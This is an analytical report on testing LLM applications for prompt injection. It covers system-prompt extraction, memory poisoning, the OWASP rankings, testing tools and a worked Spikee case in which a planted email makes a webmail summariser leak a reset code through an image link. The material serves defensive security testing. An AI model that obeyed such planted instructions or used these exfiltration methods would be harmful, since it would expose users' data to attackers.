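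Atkinson demonstrates this with *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, which describes output2prompt, a technique for working backwards from an application's ordinary answers to its system prompt. The slides keep the paper's most important point for a threat assessment, which is that the attacker needs only normal text output, not the model's internal probabilities or a jailbreak. He also explains that the motive is to copy a competitor's product by recovering the instructions that make it distinctive.

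He then shows two results. In one, the original prompt describes a playful guide called Quanta that listens with empathy and asks open-ended questions. The recovered version keeps the name and all these traits but words them differently, and it describes Quanta in the third person, whereas the original addresses it directly. The other result is a recovered prompt for an assistant that makes flashcards for medical students. The slide text includes no original to compare it with, and the promise to boost the student's learning appears twice in the recovered prompt's last sentence.

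The text of the slides doesn't include a success rate, how many answers the technique needs, which models it works on or what a failure looks like. Two good examples show that the attack can work, but a tester needs the missing details to decide whether to spend half a day on it. The technique recovered the gist of Quanta's prompt but not the exact text. That could be enough to copy a product, but it would be much less useful for stealing a password that a developer had left in the prompt, because one wrong character makes a password worthless.

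It is also hard to see what the regression test would be. It would need a rule for passing, so somebody would have to decide how close a paraphrase may come to the original before the application fails. It would also need a fix to protect, and Atkinson's answer to whether a system prompt can stay secret is "No… Not really". The sensible check is whether the prompt contains anything that would do damage if it leaked. If the client provides the prompt, a tester can check this by reading it, without needing the paper's attack. Atkinson recommends this kind of access (white-box testing) for other reasons, including cost and more reproducible coverage of a model whose answers vary.

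An earlier slide in the same set, on CVE-2023-36258, fits the slogan better. The flaw was in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, which turned text from a prompt into Python code and ran it, so an attacker could take over the whole system. The slide gives the affected function, a CVSS score of 9.8, the cause and the version that fixes it. A developer could write a regression test from that in an afternoon. The slides differ mostly because LangChain's flaw was in ordinary code, which somebody could repair.

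Atkinson also describes an attack in which a web page or document plants instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, causing the application to send the user's later conversations to the attacker. He cites no academic paper for this attack, linking instead to an article on the site Learn Prompting and to the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes exploits against commercial AI products. In this one slide set, the blog supplied a full account of harm to a user of a real product, whereas the paper came with two sample outputs.

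Rehberger tried to bring the two kinds of writing together in *Trust No AI* (2024). The paper collects exploits he had already documented and groups them by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security professionals conventionally aim to protect. This gives academics a set of attacks on products people use, and gives testers terms their clients already know for describing impact. For example, a stolen invoice is a loss of confidentiality, and an assistant that stops working whenever it receives a suspicious message is a loss of availability. The paper can't provide a success rate, however, because it doesn't record failed attempts.

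### An old figure described as recent

Figures from research reach testers more easily than methods do. The testing company Evolve Security opens its April 2026 guide, *How to Test for Prompt Injection*, with "recent research" that found 86% of 36 production applications vulnerable, but it names no source.

The figure almost certainly comes from Liu and colleagues' 2023 HouYi study, in which the attack succeeded against 31 of 36 applications. 31 is the only count out of 36 that rounds to 86%, so another study could be the source only if it had tested and broken the same numbers of products.

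If so, the research was about three years old when Evolve Security called it recent, and few of those 36 applications can still be running 2023 models. The guide also doesn't mention that the study defined "vulnerable" broadly.

Evolve Security also doesn't mention that the study covered only direct injection, which is a more serious omission. It reasonably tells readers that indirect injection is far more dangerous and that fewer teams test for it. A buyer could easily conclude that a stranger's email can hijack 86% of products, which the study did not test.

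One guide is not enough to establish how often figures lose their context between a paper and sales material. This one left out the date, the definition and the type of attack, each of which would have made the number less alarming. It also doesn't mention HouYi's procedure of fitting each attack to the application, although Evolve Security gives similar advice based on its own engagements. The company reports that the most significant flaws come from how the parts of an application fit together, such as two tool permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Evolve Security sells human testing and so has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound, because no published list of attacks can include a client's particular combination of permissions.

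Evolve Security makes a smaller error in the same opening paragraph, writing that OWASP has ranked prompt injection first for two consecutive years. By then OWASP had ranked it first in two consecutive editions, which were not published yearly.

### How OWASP compiles its Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. Testers use these lists as a shared vocabulary. Atkinson, for example, advises mapping each component of an application against the list for LLMs.

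Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the early versions of the OWASP list to May and October 2023, and the edition labelled 2025 to November 2024. The next edition came out in August 2026. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* shows prompt injection ranked first in the October 2023 version, and it ranked first again in the 2025 and 2026 editions. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) mistakenly describes this as the "third year in a row", and Evolve Security makes the same mistake.

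Inie and colleagues report that contributors to the original list first had to discuss what a vulnerability in a language model was, and then chose ten risks. Every edition before 2026 relied on the judgement of practitioners, who numbered in the hundreds by the later editions. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to affect the ranking.

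For the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

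The table shows five entries for which published remarks compare the vote with the incidents. The ranks come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and unbounded consumption means letting someone run up unlimited computing costs.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
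| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | In close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | In close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Practitioners' votes pushed it up |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

The weights do not fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both measures, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP presumably combined more detailed measures than ranks, perhaps scores on which prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

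The category also covers more than the attack testers usually mean by prompt injection. In Coker's summary of the 2026 edition, prompt injection occurs when input from a malicious actor or a legitimate user changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and the consequences include biased or harmful content. Someone who voted for the category may have been thinking of jailbreaks, or even of legitimate users changing the model's behaviour by accident.

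### First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents

OWASP acknowledges that incident counts alone would have left prompt injection off the list. It attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database, and concludes that the count understates the risk. Invicti, which sells application security tools, goes further, saying the low count means the defences are working.

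That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. In that case, practitioners are overrating prompt injection. They have read about it since 2022, many have watched a demonstration, and some sell protection against it. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, accepts the defence effect but points out that practitioners voted on what worries them, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Academic research alone could widen that gap, because a steady supply of papers in which attacks succeed would keep prompt injection at the top of a vote whether or not anyone was attacking real companies.

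Other industry statements cast doubt on the defence effect. Evolve Security claims that most security teams have no formal process for testing for prompt injection, which suggests they are not fighting it hard, although a team can install defences without testing them. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models' own resistance can't explain the low count. The explanation would have to be restrictions around the model, such as limited permissions, but OWASP's emphatic advice to adopt these suggests that many teams have not done so.

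A more mundane explanation is that prompt injection often leaves no public record. Flaws in home-made assistants seldom get a CVE, the victim may never notice, and a penetration tester's finding goes into a confidential report. Even when an incident becomes public, whoever describes it may mention only the result. If an injected email makes an assistant send out invoices, someone classifying the case could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, particularly if the public record doesn't establish why the assistant sent them.

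Someone would have to count the attacks on similar applications with and without defences to decide between these explanations. If the defence effect is real, the unprotected applications should show many attacks. The 6,639 incidents cannot settle this because they include no information about applications that had no incidents.

Practitioners still have a fair case for ranking prompt injection highly, because researchers, including Nasr and colleagues, have repeatedly shown that it works when a capable attacker tries it. That is evidence of how easily an attack succeeds, not of how often anyone will attempt one, so a tester who writes "OWASP's number one risk" beside a finding has not told the client how likely an attack is. The tester has to base the severity rating on the client's own application and on what an attacker would gain.

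The ranking process is also somewhat circular. Practitioners vote prompt injection into first place, and testing companies then cite the ranking to clients as a reason to buy a test. The incident data is the first outside check on this process, and it raised misinformation, which voters had placed near the bottom, by two places.

### Testing what a fooled model can reach

The high ranking of excessive agency has better support, since it ranked high in both the vote and the incidents. In the press release for the new list from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues that enterprises should start by limiting what a manipulated agent can reach. Bargury has a product to sell, but OWASP's project leads also advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone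 succeeds. David C of the NCSC reached much the same conclusion eight months earlier.

This advice also makes a tester's work easier to repeat. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. A tester has to send an email many times to measure how often it fools the assistant. But a single attempt will usually show whether the assistant's credentials can open every mailbox in the company or only one, and a retest will give the same result unless someone has changed the permissions.

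Larry Maccherone of Lumenize agrees with the advice in principle but expects the industry to misread it. He thinks security teams will respond by adding approval steps and policy checks, which cannot cover behaviour that an agent generates afresh on every run. He would put the effort into noticing failures quickly and tracing their causes. This gives penetration testers a reason to check whether the client's monitoring detected the attack, as well as whether the attack worked. A log showing the assistant forwarding an invoice to a stranger is useful evidence for the report, and it is more worrying if nobody at the client had looked at it.

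OWASP also divides these risks between two lists, which affects scoping. Its LLM Top 10 covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and have effects elsewhere, the risk belongs to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The email assistant falls under the agentic list once it can send mail. A client who asks only for a test "against the OWASP LLM Top 10" may therefore have chosen the wrong list for the part of the system that can do the most damage. Testers can best raise this during scoping, before the number of days is set.

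## Published testing methods and tools

The OWASP Top 10 ranks risks but does not explain how to test for them. OWASP publishes separate documents on testing, and several free tools automate part of the work.

### From a "black art" to an eight-phase manual

In June 2024, an early draft from OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (2024) called the red teaming of generative AI "still a black art". OWASP has since published three longer documents on the subject. The first, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), is a primer that lists techniques without giving full procedures. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, the AI Testing Guide, a catalogue of individual tests, followed in November 2025. OWASP lists the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

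The newest published testing method is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, which divides an engagement into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment. Testers agree on the scope, gather information about the target, and map every point where someone could influence it. They then attack, check whether the effects outlast the session, and measure the damage. The last two phases are reporting and remediation.

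Most of this would be familiar to penetration testers. The check for lasting effects matters more than usual because an injection can persist in an assistant's memory. The draft also asked testers to turn each successful attack into a regression test and to include a way to detect the attack. A client who later changes models could then rerun the old attacks without hiring anyone. NeuralTrust has an interest in praising the manual, which features one of the company's jailbreaks in an appendix.

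OWASP also has a page for buyers, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, which lists criteria for judging companies that sell AI red teaming or automated tools for it.

### Four places to look for one weakness

In the 2025 guide, OWASP divides testing into four phases. The first covers the model alone. The second, implementation, covers the protections around it, such as filters and the system prompt, along with any documents the application retrieves. The third covers the rest of the system, including ordinary software flaws and what the model can do through other components. The fourth covers what happens when people and other AI systems rely on the output.

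A tester could first send hostile text to the email assistant's bare model, then try the same text against the assistant with its filters on. Next, the tester would check what the mail tool can reach, and finally whether staff approve outgoing messages without reading them. Testing in this order shows who can fix the problem. If an attack works on the bare model but not on the assistant, the client's own protections are blocking it. If it works only on the assistant, the cause is probably something the client added.

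The guide's checklists for these phases contain more than 200 items, which leaves about 11 minutes per item in a five-day engagement. Some items, such as looking for clues in a graphics processor's workload, have little to do with a typical client. OWASP also suggests using a model's public interface to investigate its structure, including its number of layers. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't provide this information, and it would not help anyone decide whether the assistant should be allowed to send mail.

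OWASP advises teams to start with the applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and to choose the items that suit those applications rather than do everything. It also doubts that testing from the outside suits systems that are closely integrated with a business, and recommends giving testers some inside knowledge or starting from an assumed breach.

In an assumed-breach test, the testers begin as if the attacker had already got in. For prompt injection, this would mean assuming that an injection has already succeeded and testing what the model can do next. For example, the tester could ask the assistant, as its user, to open a colleague's mailbox. This is worth testing because, according to OWASP, the Microsoft Copilot exploits presented at Black Hat in 2024 mostly took advantage of weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model.

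### The AI Testing Guide's list of tests

The AI Testing Guide is closer to a list that a tester could put in a contract. OWASP's repository for the guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. skills.cat's *owasp ai testing*, a third-party adaptation, gives the total as 44, so a client should ask for the test names rather than rely on a count.

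Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate tests, AITG-APP-01 and AITG-APP-02. A client who orders only the first could receive a clean result even though no one tested the assistant with a malicious email.

In the table, the test names are OWASP's, while the examples and evidence are illustrations for the email assistant.

| OWASP test | Example on the email assistant | Evidence to keep |
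|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (APP-01) | A user gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt | The conversation, and the real prompt for comparison |
| Indirect prompt injection (APP-02) | A stranger's email changes what the assistant does when asked for a summary | The email, the user's request and the log of tool calls |
| Agentic behaviour limits (APP-06) | The assistant sends a message without asking for approval | A log with the sent message and no approval |
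| Plugin boundary violations (INF-03) | The mail tool opens another employee's mailbox | The tool's permissions, and a record of the attempt |
| Runtime exfiltration (DAT-02) | An invoice leaves the company | A copy of the outgoing message |

The direct injection test on this assistant would check whether a user can obtain the system prompt. The tester would make several attempts, revising them in response to the answers, and compare anything that looks like a prompt with the real one. The expected result is that no confidential part of the system prompt appears. The tester would record the failed attempts too, along with the date, model version and settings.

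An assistant that sends out an invoice because of one hostile email could fail APP-02, APP-06 and DAT-02. A report organised by test number might present this single weakness as three findings. The catalogue is better for checking coverage than for organising the report.

### Fifteen attempts

In its red teaming guide, OWASP accepts that one successful prompt injection may be enough to indicate a vulnerability, but recommends further attempts to see whether the result can be reproduced. It also recommends repeating failed attacks. For example, it says testers should flag a potential vulnerability if a prompt succeeds after 15 attempts.

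If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that an attack works at least once in 15 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

| True success rate | Chance of seeing it at least once in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Fifteen attempts are therefore plenty to detect an attack that works three times in ten. But an attack with a 5% success rate would fail all fifteen times in almost half of such tests, and an attacker who can send 100 emails would almost certainly succeed with it at least once. OWASP gives the number as an illustration, not a standard, and a tester who uses it should report "no successes in 15 attempts" rather than "not vulnerable".

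The draft manual that NeuralTrust described includes a measure called pass@k, which uses the same formula as ASR@10 but with *k* attempts instead of ten. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@15 of 54%.

### Guidance from governments and industry bodies

Official guidance mostly covers how to organise a test. OWASP defers to NIST on scope. In its generative AI profile (AI 600-1), NIST asks teams to consider the stage of the system's lifecycle, the source of each risk, and whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider environment. NIST also links the quality of red teaming to the team's background and expertise. This guidance helps a client plan a test and choose who does it, but the tester still has to design the attack and decide how to check whether it succeeded.

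AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into three processes, with sample deliverables for each. The samples can show a client who has never commissioned such a test what the paperwork should look like. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has a starter kit for testing LLM applications. It distinguishes testing the output from testing individual components, and covers the consistency of results.

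For agents, OWASP's *AI security testing* refers readers to a red teaming guide that OWASP produced with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That guide is more relevant to the email assistant, since most of the possible damage comes from the assistant's tools.

Many companies buy penetration tests because a customer or auditor expects one, so the auditor's standards also matter. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, argues that three widely used standards for security controls, SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, contain no controls specific to prompt injection. The standards do require companies to manage access, which limits what an assistant can reach if an injection succeeds, but a company could meet them without testing its assistant for prompt injection.

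### What the open tools do

Open-source tools send many attacks to a model or application and sort the responses. Leon Derczynski, who co-wrote the interview study of hobbyists, started garak, one of the best-known of these tools, which NVIDIA now maintains. Microsoft develops PyRIT. Developers can also use a third tool, Promptfoo, for ordinary quality checks. The newest of the four is AVISE, from the University of Oulu. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents it as a framework for building automated security tests.

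| Tool | Main target | Source of attacks | Success check | Repeated attempts | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Models | Mostly fixed collections | Automatic detectors | The user sets the number of outputs per prompt | Pass rates for each group of attacks |
| PyRIT | Models and applications | Prompts from the tester, or a model that writes them | Scorers chosen by the tester | Some attacks try again after a refusal | Logs, without a formal report |
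| promptfoo | Models and applications | Tests written by the user or generated to suit the application | Rules written by the user, or a model as judge | The user sets the number of repeats | Results for each test |
| AVISE | Models and other AI systems | Tests built by researchers or users | One or more evaluators, which may include a model | The user sets the number of runs | Logs, verdicts and a summary written by a model |

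Lempinen and colleagues criticise garak for relying heavily on fixed attacks and for a high margin of error. They say PyRIT requires a lot of skill in writing prompts and has fairly low success rates with single prompts. They took these criticisms from earlier studies, so some may no longer apply to current versions. The criticism of fixed attacks matters most to a tester, given what Nasr and colleagues achieved with adaptive ones.

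A more basic difficulty is delivering the attack. OWASP notes that these tools typically test a standalone model or a web interface. To test the email assistant for indirect injection, the software would have to send an email, wait for it to arrive, ask for a summary as the user, and check the tool log. A tool connected only to the chat window could not run this test, however many attacks it contained. A tester can write the missing connection, but that takes time, and the client should know whether the quoted days include it.

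OWASP warns that a model that passes the tool's tests may still fail others, and that a model that fails may have faced attacks designed for a different kind of model. It therefore recommends checking the tool's results by hand and trying to reproduce any weakness in the real system. For testing filters, it suggests that hand-written test cases may be more efficient than trying to get the model to produce a hostile answer.

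### Repeated runs and unreliable judges

Lempinen and colleagues cite a broader criticism by Dobslaw and colleagues, who concluded that most frameworks for testing language models treat each run in isolation. Dobslaw and colleagues argued that testers need to combine the results of many runs because the models' outputs vary. They also wanted people and language models to judge the results together.

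Three of the four tools in the table now let the user repeat the same test, which answers part of the criticism. But Lempinen and colleagues leave the number of runs to the user because each run uses computing power, so a tester who is short of time can still run the test only once. Someone also still has to decide what the combined result means, for example whether an application passes if an attack works in two runs out of 50.

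Repeating a test also can't correct a faulty success check. Lempinen and colleagues demonstrated AVISE with 25 jailbreak tests, each a conversation in which the user hides a harmful purpose. All nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. A language model judged the results with 92% accuracy, which would mean about two wrong verdicts in every 25.

That accuracy may be good enough to compare models, but it could make a retest misleading. Suppose a judge with the same accuracy misjudged successful and failed attacks at the same rate. After a complete fix, the attack would never work, but it would still appear to succeed in about 8% of runs. Running it a thousand times would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. If the attack worked 30% of the time before the fix, the judge would report about 33%, so the error would be easy to overlook at that stage.

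Many prompt injection tests can avoid this problem by using a short program, like AgentDojo's, to check what the assistant did. Using a language model as the judge makes more sense when the harm is in the wording, such as a summary that misleads the user. Even then, a person should read every success that goes into the report and a sample of the failures.

### A library of 279 prompts

Jannawar tried to combine research and practice in one collection of 279 attack prompts, taken from winning entries in security contests, an industry red-teaming competition and peer-reviewed papers. He sorted the prompts into 13 files and linked them to six of the risks in the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs. Prompts that have already worked somewhere are a better basis for the collection than prompts a researcher invents for it.

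Only some of the 279 prompts test for prompt injection that an outsider might attempt. The largest group, with 82 prompts, is for applications that retrieve documents and add them to the model's input. Another 52 are meant to expose sensitive data, and 25 are labelled direct injection. But 30 test for misinformation and another 30 for harmful or off-topic answers. A client told that an assistant withstood "279 attacks" would therefore need to know how many were meant to make it act on an outsider's behalf.

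Jannawar ran the prompts through AegisLLM, his own testing software, against three targets he had built: a basic application, a hardened one, and one that retrieves documents. The hardened target withstood the fixed library of prompts. He then used a genetic algorithm, which changes prompts, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats the process. This succeeded against all three targets within three to five rounds.

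This agrees with Nasr and colleagues' results, but Jannawar's experiment adds less than it seems to, because three applications built by the same researcher can't show how often a client's application would fail. The comparison between fixed and evolved prompts would also need to give both the same number of attempts, since some of the fixed prompts might have worked if repeated.

The scoring rule also poses a problem for penetration testers. Avoiding a refusal accounts for 30% of the score, leaked information for 25%, and length for 5%, so a long, cooperative answer could score 35% without harming anyone. Partial credit is reasonable for guiding a search, since the algorithm needs some reward for getting closer, but testers should use a separate, stricter rule to decide what counts as a finding.

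Jannawar checked his judge, a language model running at temperature 0, against two working security professionals, who agreed with it on 86 of 91 sampled responses (94.5%). None of the disagreements was between a clear success and a clear failure. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 91, the true rate of such disagreements could still be around 3%. Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge more consistent but does not ensure that its judgments are correct.

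Jannawar offers the library for others to reuse, so it will become less informative as developers train models and tune filters on its prompts. Collecting prompts from recent contests should stay useful for longer, provided somebody keeps doing it.

### A branch of cyber red teaming or a broader practice

Testers also disagree about what AI red teaming is for. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a branch of cyber red teaming, in which a team imitates a realistic adversary under agreed rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a broader practice that examines how models, people and institutions affect one another, and criticizes the usual focus on flaws in a single model.

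The disagreement affects how a tester starts. On the cyber view, the tester chooses an attacker, such as a stranger who knows an employee's email address, and looks for a way that attacker could reach something valuable. On the broader view, harm can occur without an attacker, so the tester might watch staff use the assistant and discover that they miss deadlines because its summaries leave out dates.

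OWASP gives an example of what the broader approach can find. A team testing a Japanese car manufacturer's chatbot asked about the legal blood alcohol limit in Japanese and in English. In English, the chatbot gave the limits of English-speaking jurisdictions, which could lead a driver in Japan to break the law. The error occurred without an attack, so a tester looking for an attacker's route to valuable data would probably have missed it.

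OWASP tries to include both approaches. It keeps traditional stages such as reconnaissance and privilege escalation, but expands the definition of an adversary to include the model. This is a strange use of "adversary", and it makes the scope very hard to limit. A team that has five days to investigate bias, misinformation, over-reliance and data theft will not investigate any of them well.

The cybersecurity view provides the better method for testing prompt injection because it starts by asking who could plant the instructions and what they would gain. The answers also give the client something to fix. The broader view remains useful for jailbreaks and for mistakes that ordinary users encounter. Its supporters are right that testing a model in isolation misses much of the danger, and a good penetration tester would agree, because data such as invoices can leave through connected tools such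 as email.

Clients can avoid most of the confusion by describing the harm they want tested instead of ordering "AI red teaming". If a client asks whether an outsider's email can move company data, the tester knows which attacks to prepare, what access to ask for and what would count as success. OWASP similarly advises everyone involved to agree on scope and objectives in advance.

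## Turning one working exploit into a repeatable test

OWASP's catalogue includes a test for indirect prompt injection, but a tester still has to write the hostile email, send it, and decide whether it worked. Spikee, an open-source tool made by penetration testers at WithSecure (now Reversec), automates much of this. According to the abstract of the 44CON talk *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), Spikee's developers worked out the method over two years of testing companies' AI features under time pressure. They have also published one small test with its results, so anyone can check what conclusions they support.

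### One harm and one mailbox

*Spikee* (Capitella, January 2025) describes an attack on LLM WebMail, a demonstration application with a button that summarises the user's inbox. The application joins the emails into one block of text, asks a model for a summary and displays the reply. It can't send mail, so a stranger can't make it forward an invoice. But a summary can contain a link to an image, and a browser normally fetches images without asking. If the model writes a secret into the image's address, the browser sends the secret to whoever runs the server at that address.

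The secret here was a password reset code in one of the user's other emails. Capitella tested only for theft of that code, because running thousands of generic attacks would have been slow and expensive. Choosing one harm also settled most of the test's design. The attacker was anyone who could email the user, the mailbox had to contain a reset code, and the attack succeeded if the code ended up in an image link.

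Spikee builds its test emails from three lists: ordinary documents, instructions (what the attacker wants done), and wordings meant to make the model obey. The test set combined a colleague's email about holiday cover, a single instruction, and 30 wordings that Spikee sorts into 15 types. Each wording appeared twice, with a different delimiter each time (the characters that set the planted text apart from the rest of the email), for a total of 60 entries.

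### The marker string and the request rate

Spikee decides whether an attack worked by searching the summary for a marker string, which testers call a canary. A good marker appears only when the attack has succeeded. A word copied from the planted instruction would be a poor marker, because it would also appear in a summary that quotes the suspicious email to warn the user. The encoded reset code is much better, because to produce it the model has to find the code in a different email and encode it.

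Even a good marker proves only that the server returned the dangerous text. If the client's web page blocks outside images, the browser never sends the code out, so the tester should open one successful summary in a browser and keep the receiving server's log of the request. The demonstration also fed its emails straight to the summary function, bypassing the mail system, so in an engagement at least one hostile message should arrive by ordinary email.

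A tester can send the 60 entries with Burp Suite, a standard program for testing websites, or with a short script that connects Spikee to the application. Capitella advises agreeing on a request rate with the client and, if in doubt, sending one request at a time. Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation* lists the defaults in Spikee 0.9.4 as four requests at once with no pause, so a tester who has agreed to send one at a time needs to change the setting.

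### The papers behind the tool

The tool's website, Reversec's *Spikee* (2025), lists the research behind it. Greshake and colleagues' paper on indirect injection describes the threat. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* provides the idea of measuring whether a model can separate data from instructions. Another listed paper proposes "spotlighting", marking untrusted text so the model can recognise it. Spikee can test a model with and without such markers, and it includes attacks meant to get around them.

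Capitella also cites five papers on stronger attacks, some of which succeeded almost every time in the papers' own tests. The January 2025 version of Spikee included none of these attacks, but the developers soon added one, Best-of-N, which randomly changes a prompt's spelling and capitals until a version works. The current version of Spikee can also attack over several turns of conversation. Reversec warns that the tool may still not match attacks that use gradients or search a model's embedding space, its numerical representation of text. Papers such as *AutoDAN* and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describe such attacks.

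Leaving out gradient-based attacks is sensible for consultants, because a client's application rarely gives them the access those attacks require, but it limits what the results show. Reversec Labs describes the aim as finding out how easily someone could compromise a system and whether off-the-shelf techniques would be enough. Those techniques were enough to compromise the webmail summariser.

### Nineteen successes out of sixty

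Spikee counted 19 successes in 60 entries, an attack success rate of 31.67%. Twelve of the 30 entries with one delimiter worked, as did 7 of the 30 with the other. Seven of the 15 types, covering 24 entries, never worked.

One successful attack is enough to report a finding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". An existence proof doesn't require a success rate. If somebody wants to compare a success rate with another number, such as the result of a retest, the tester has to report the uncertainty in that rate.

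A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and it works badly on small samples. In simulations with 100 results each, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When every attempt fails, the textbook interval shrinks to exactly zero, as if the tester had proved the attack impossible. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

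(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96. For 19 successes in 60, it runs from about 21% to 44%.

That interval is still too narrow because the formula assumes 60 independent attempts. The entries are 30 wordings, each used twice, and wordings of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the 15 types as the independent units widens the interval to roughly 15% to 49%. This is still approximate, since Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped data is also unreliable on small samples.

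The 60 entries also don't represent all the emails an attacker might write. The interval describes wordings like those in Spikee's collection, so a client shouldn't read it as the chance that the next real attack will succeed.

The difference between the delimiters, 40% against 23%, is weaker evidence than it looks. Every wording appeared once with each delimiter, so the fair comparison is between the two results for each wording. The totals differ by five, so at least five wordings worked with only one delimiter. Even in the strongest case, where exactly five did and all worked with the same one, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16. The tester should keep both delimiters for the retest.

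### Sending the same email again

The demonstration ran each entry once, so its results don't show whether any of the 19 successful emails works every time or succeeded by chance. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts, although the method that produced it had a reported attack success rate of 80%. In the paper's tests, the success rates of published attacks fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a prompt had to pass ten checks in a row.

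Their own results indicate that the judge caused that fall. The drop disappeared when they set the judging model's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same text the same verdict each time. Checking for a marker string is consistent in the same way. The target's output can still vary, which Monteuuis and colleagues observed in some models even at temperature 0.

A tester can turn one exploit into a repeatable test by resending a successful email, unchanged, a fixed number of times. If it works in 14 of 20 fresh attempts, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 48% to 85%. Because the email and the application stay the same, these attempts are much closer to independent than Spikee's 60 entries were. The 20 should not include the attempt that led the tester to choose this email, since that one was bound to be a success.

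The tester can then state in the finding how many times the developer should replay the email. If the attack works with probability *p*, a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once takes log(0.05)/log(1 − *p*) replays, rounded up. That is three replays for an attack that works 70% of the time, nine for one that works 30% of the time, and 59 for one that works 5% of the time.

### How much repetition helps an attacker

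Attackers can also retry an attack. One that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

This formula holds only if the chance of success is the same on every attempt. Suppose two email assistants each have an ASR of 5%. On the first, every hostile email has a 5% chance of working. On the second, one hostile email in 20 always works and the rest never do. Sending one email 20 times gives the attacker a 64% chance against the first assistant but only 5% against the second, where sending 20 different emails would work better. A tester who has tried each email only once can't tell the two assistants apart.

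NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case, so some cases must have been far more resistant than others.

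Results for newer Claude models show the same pattern. The table compares them with the simple formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

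| Target | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
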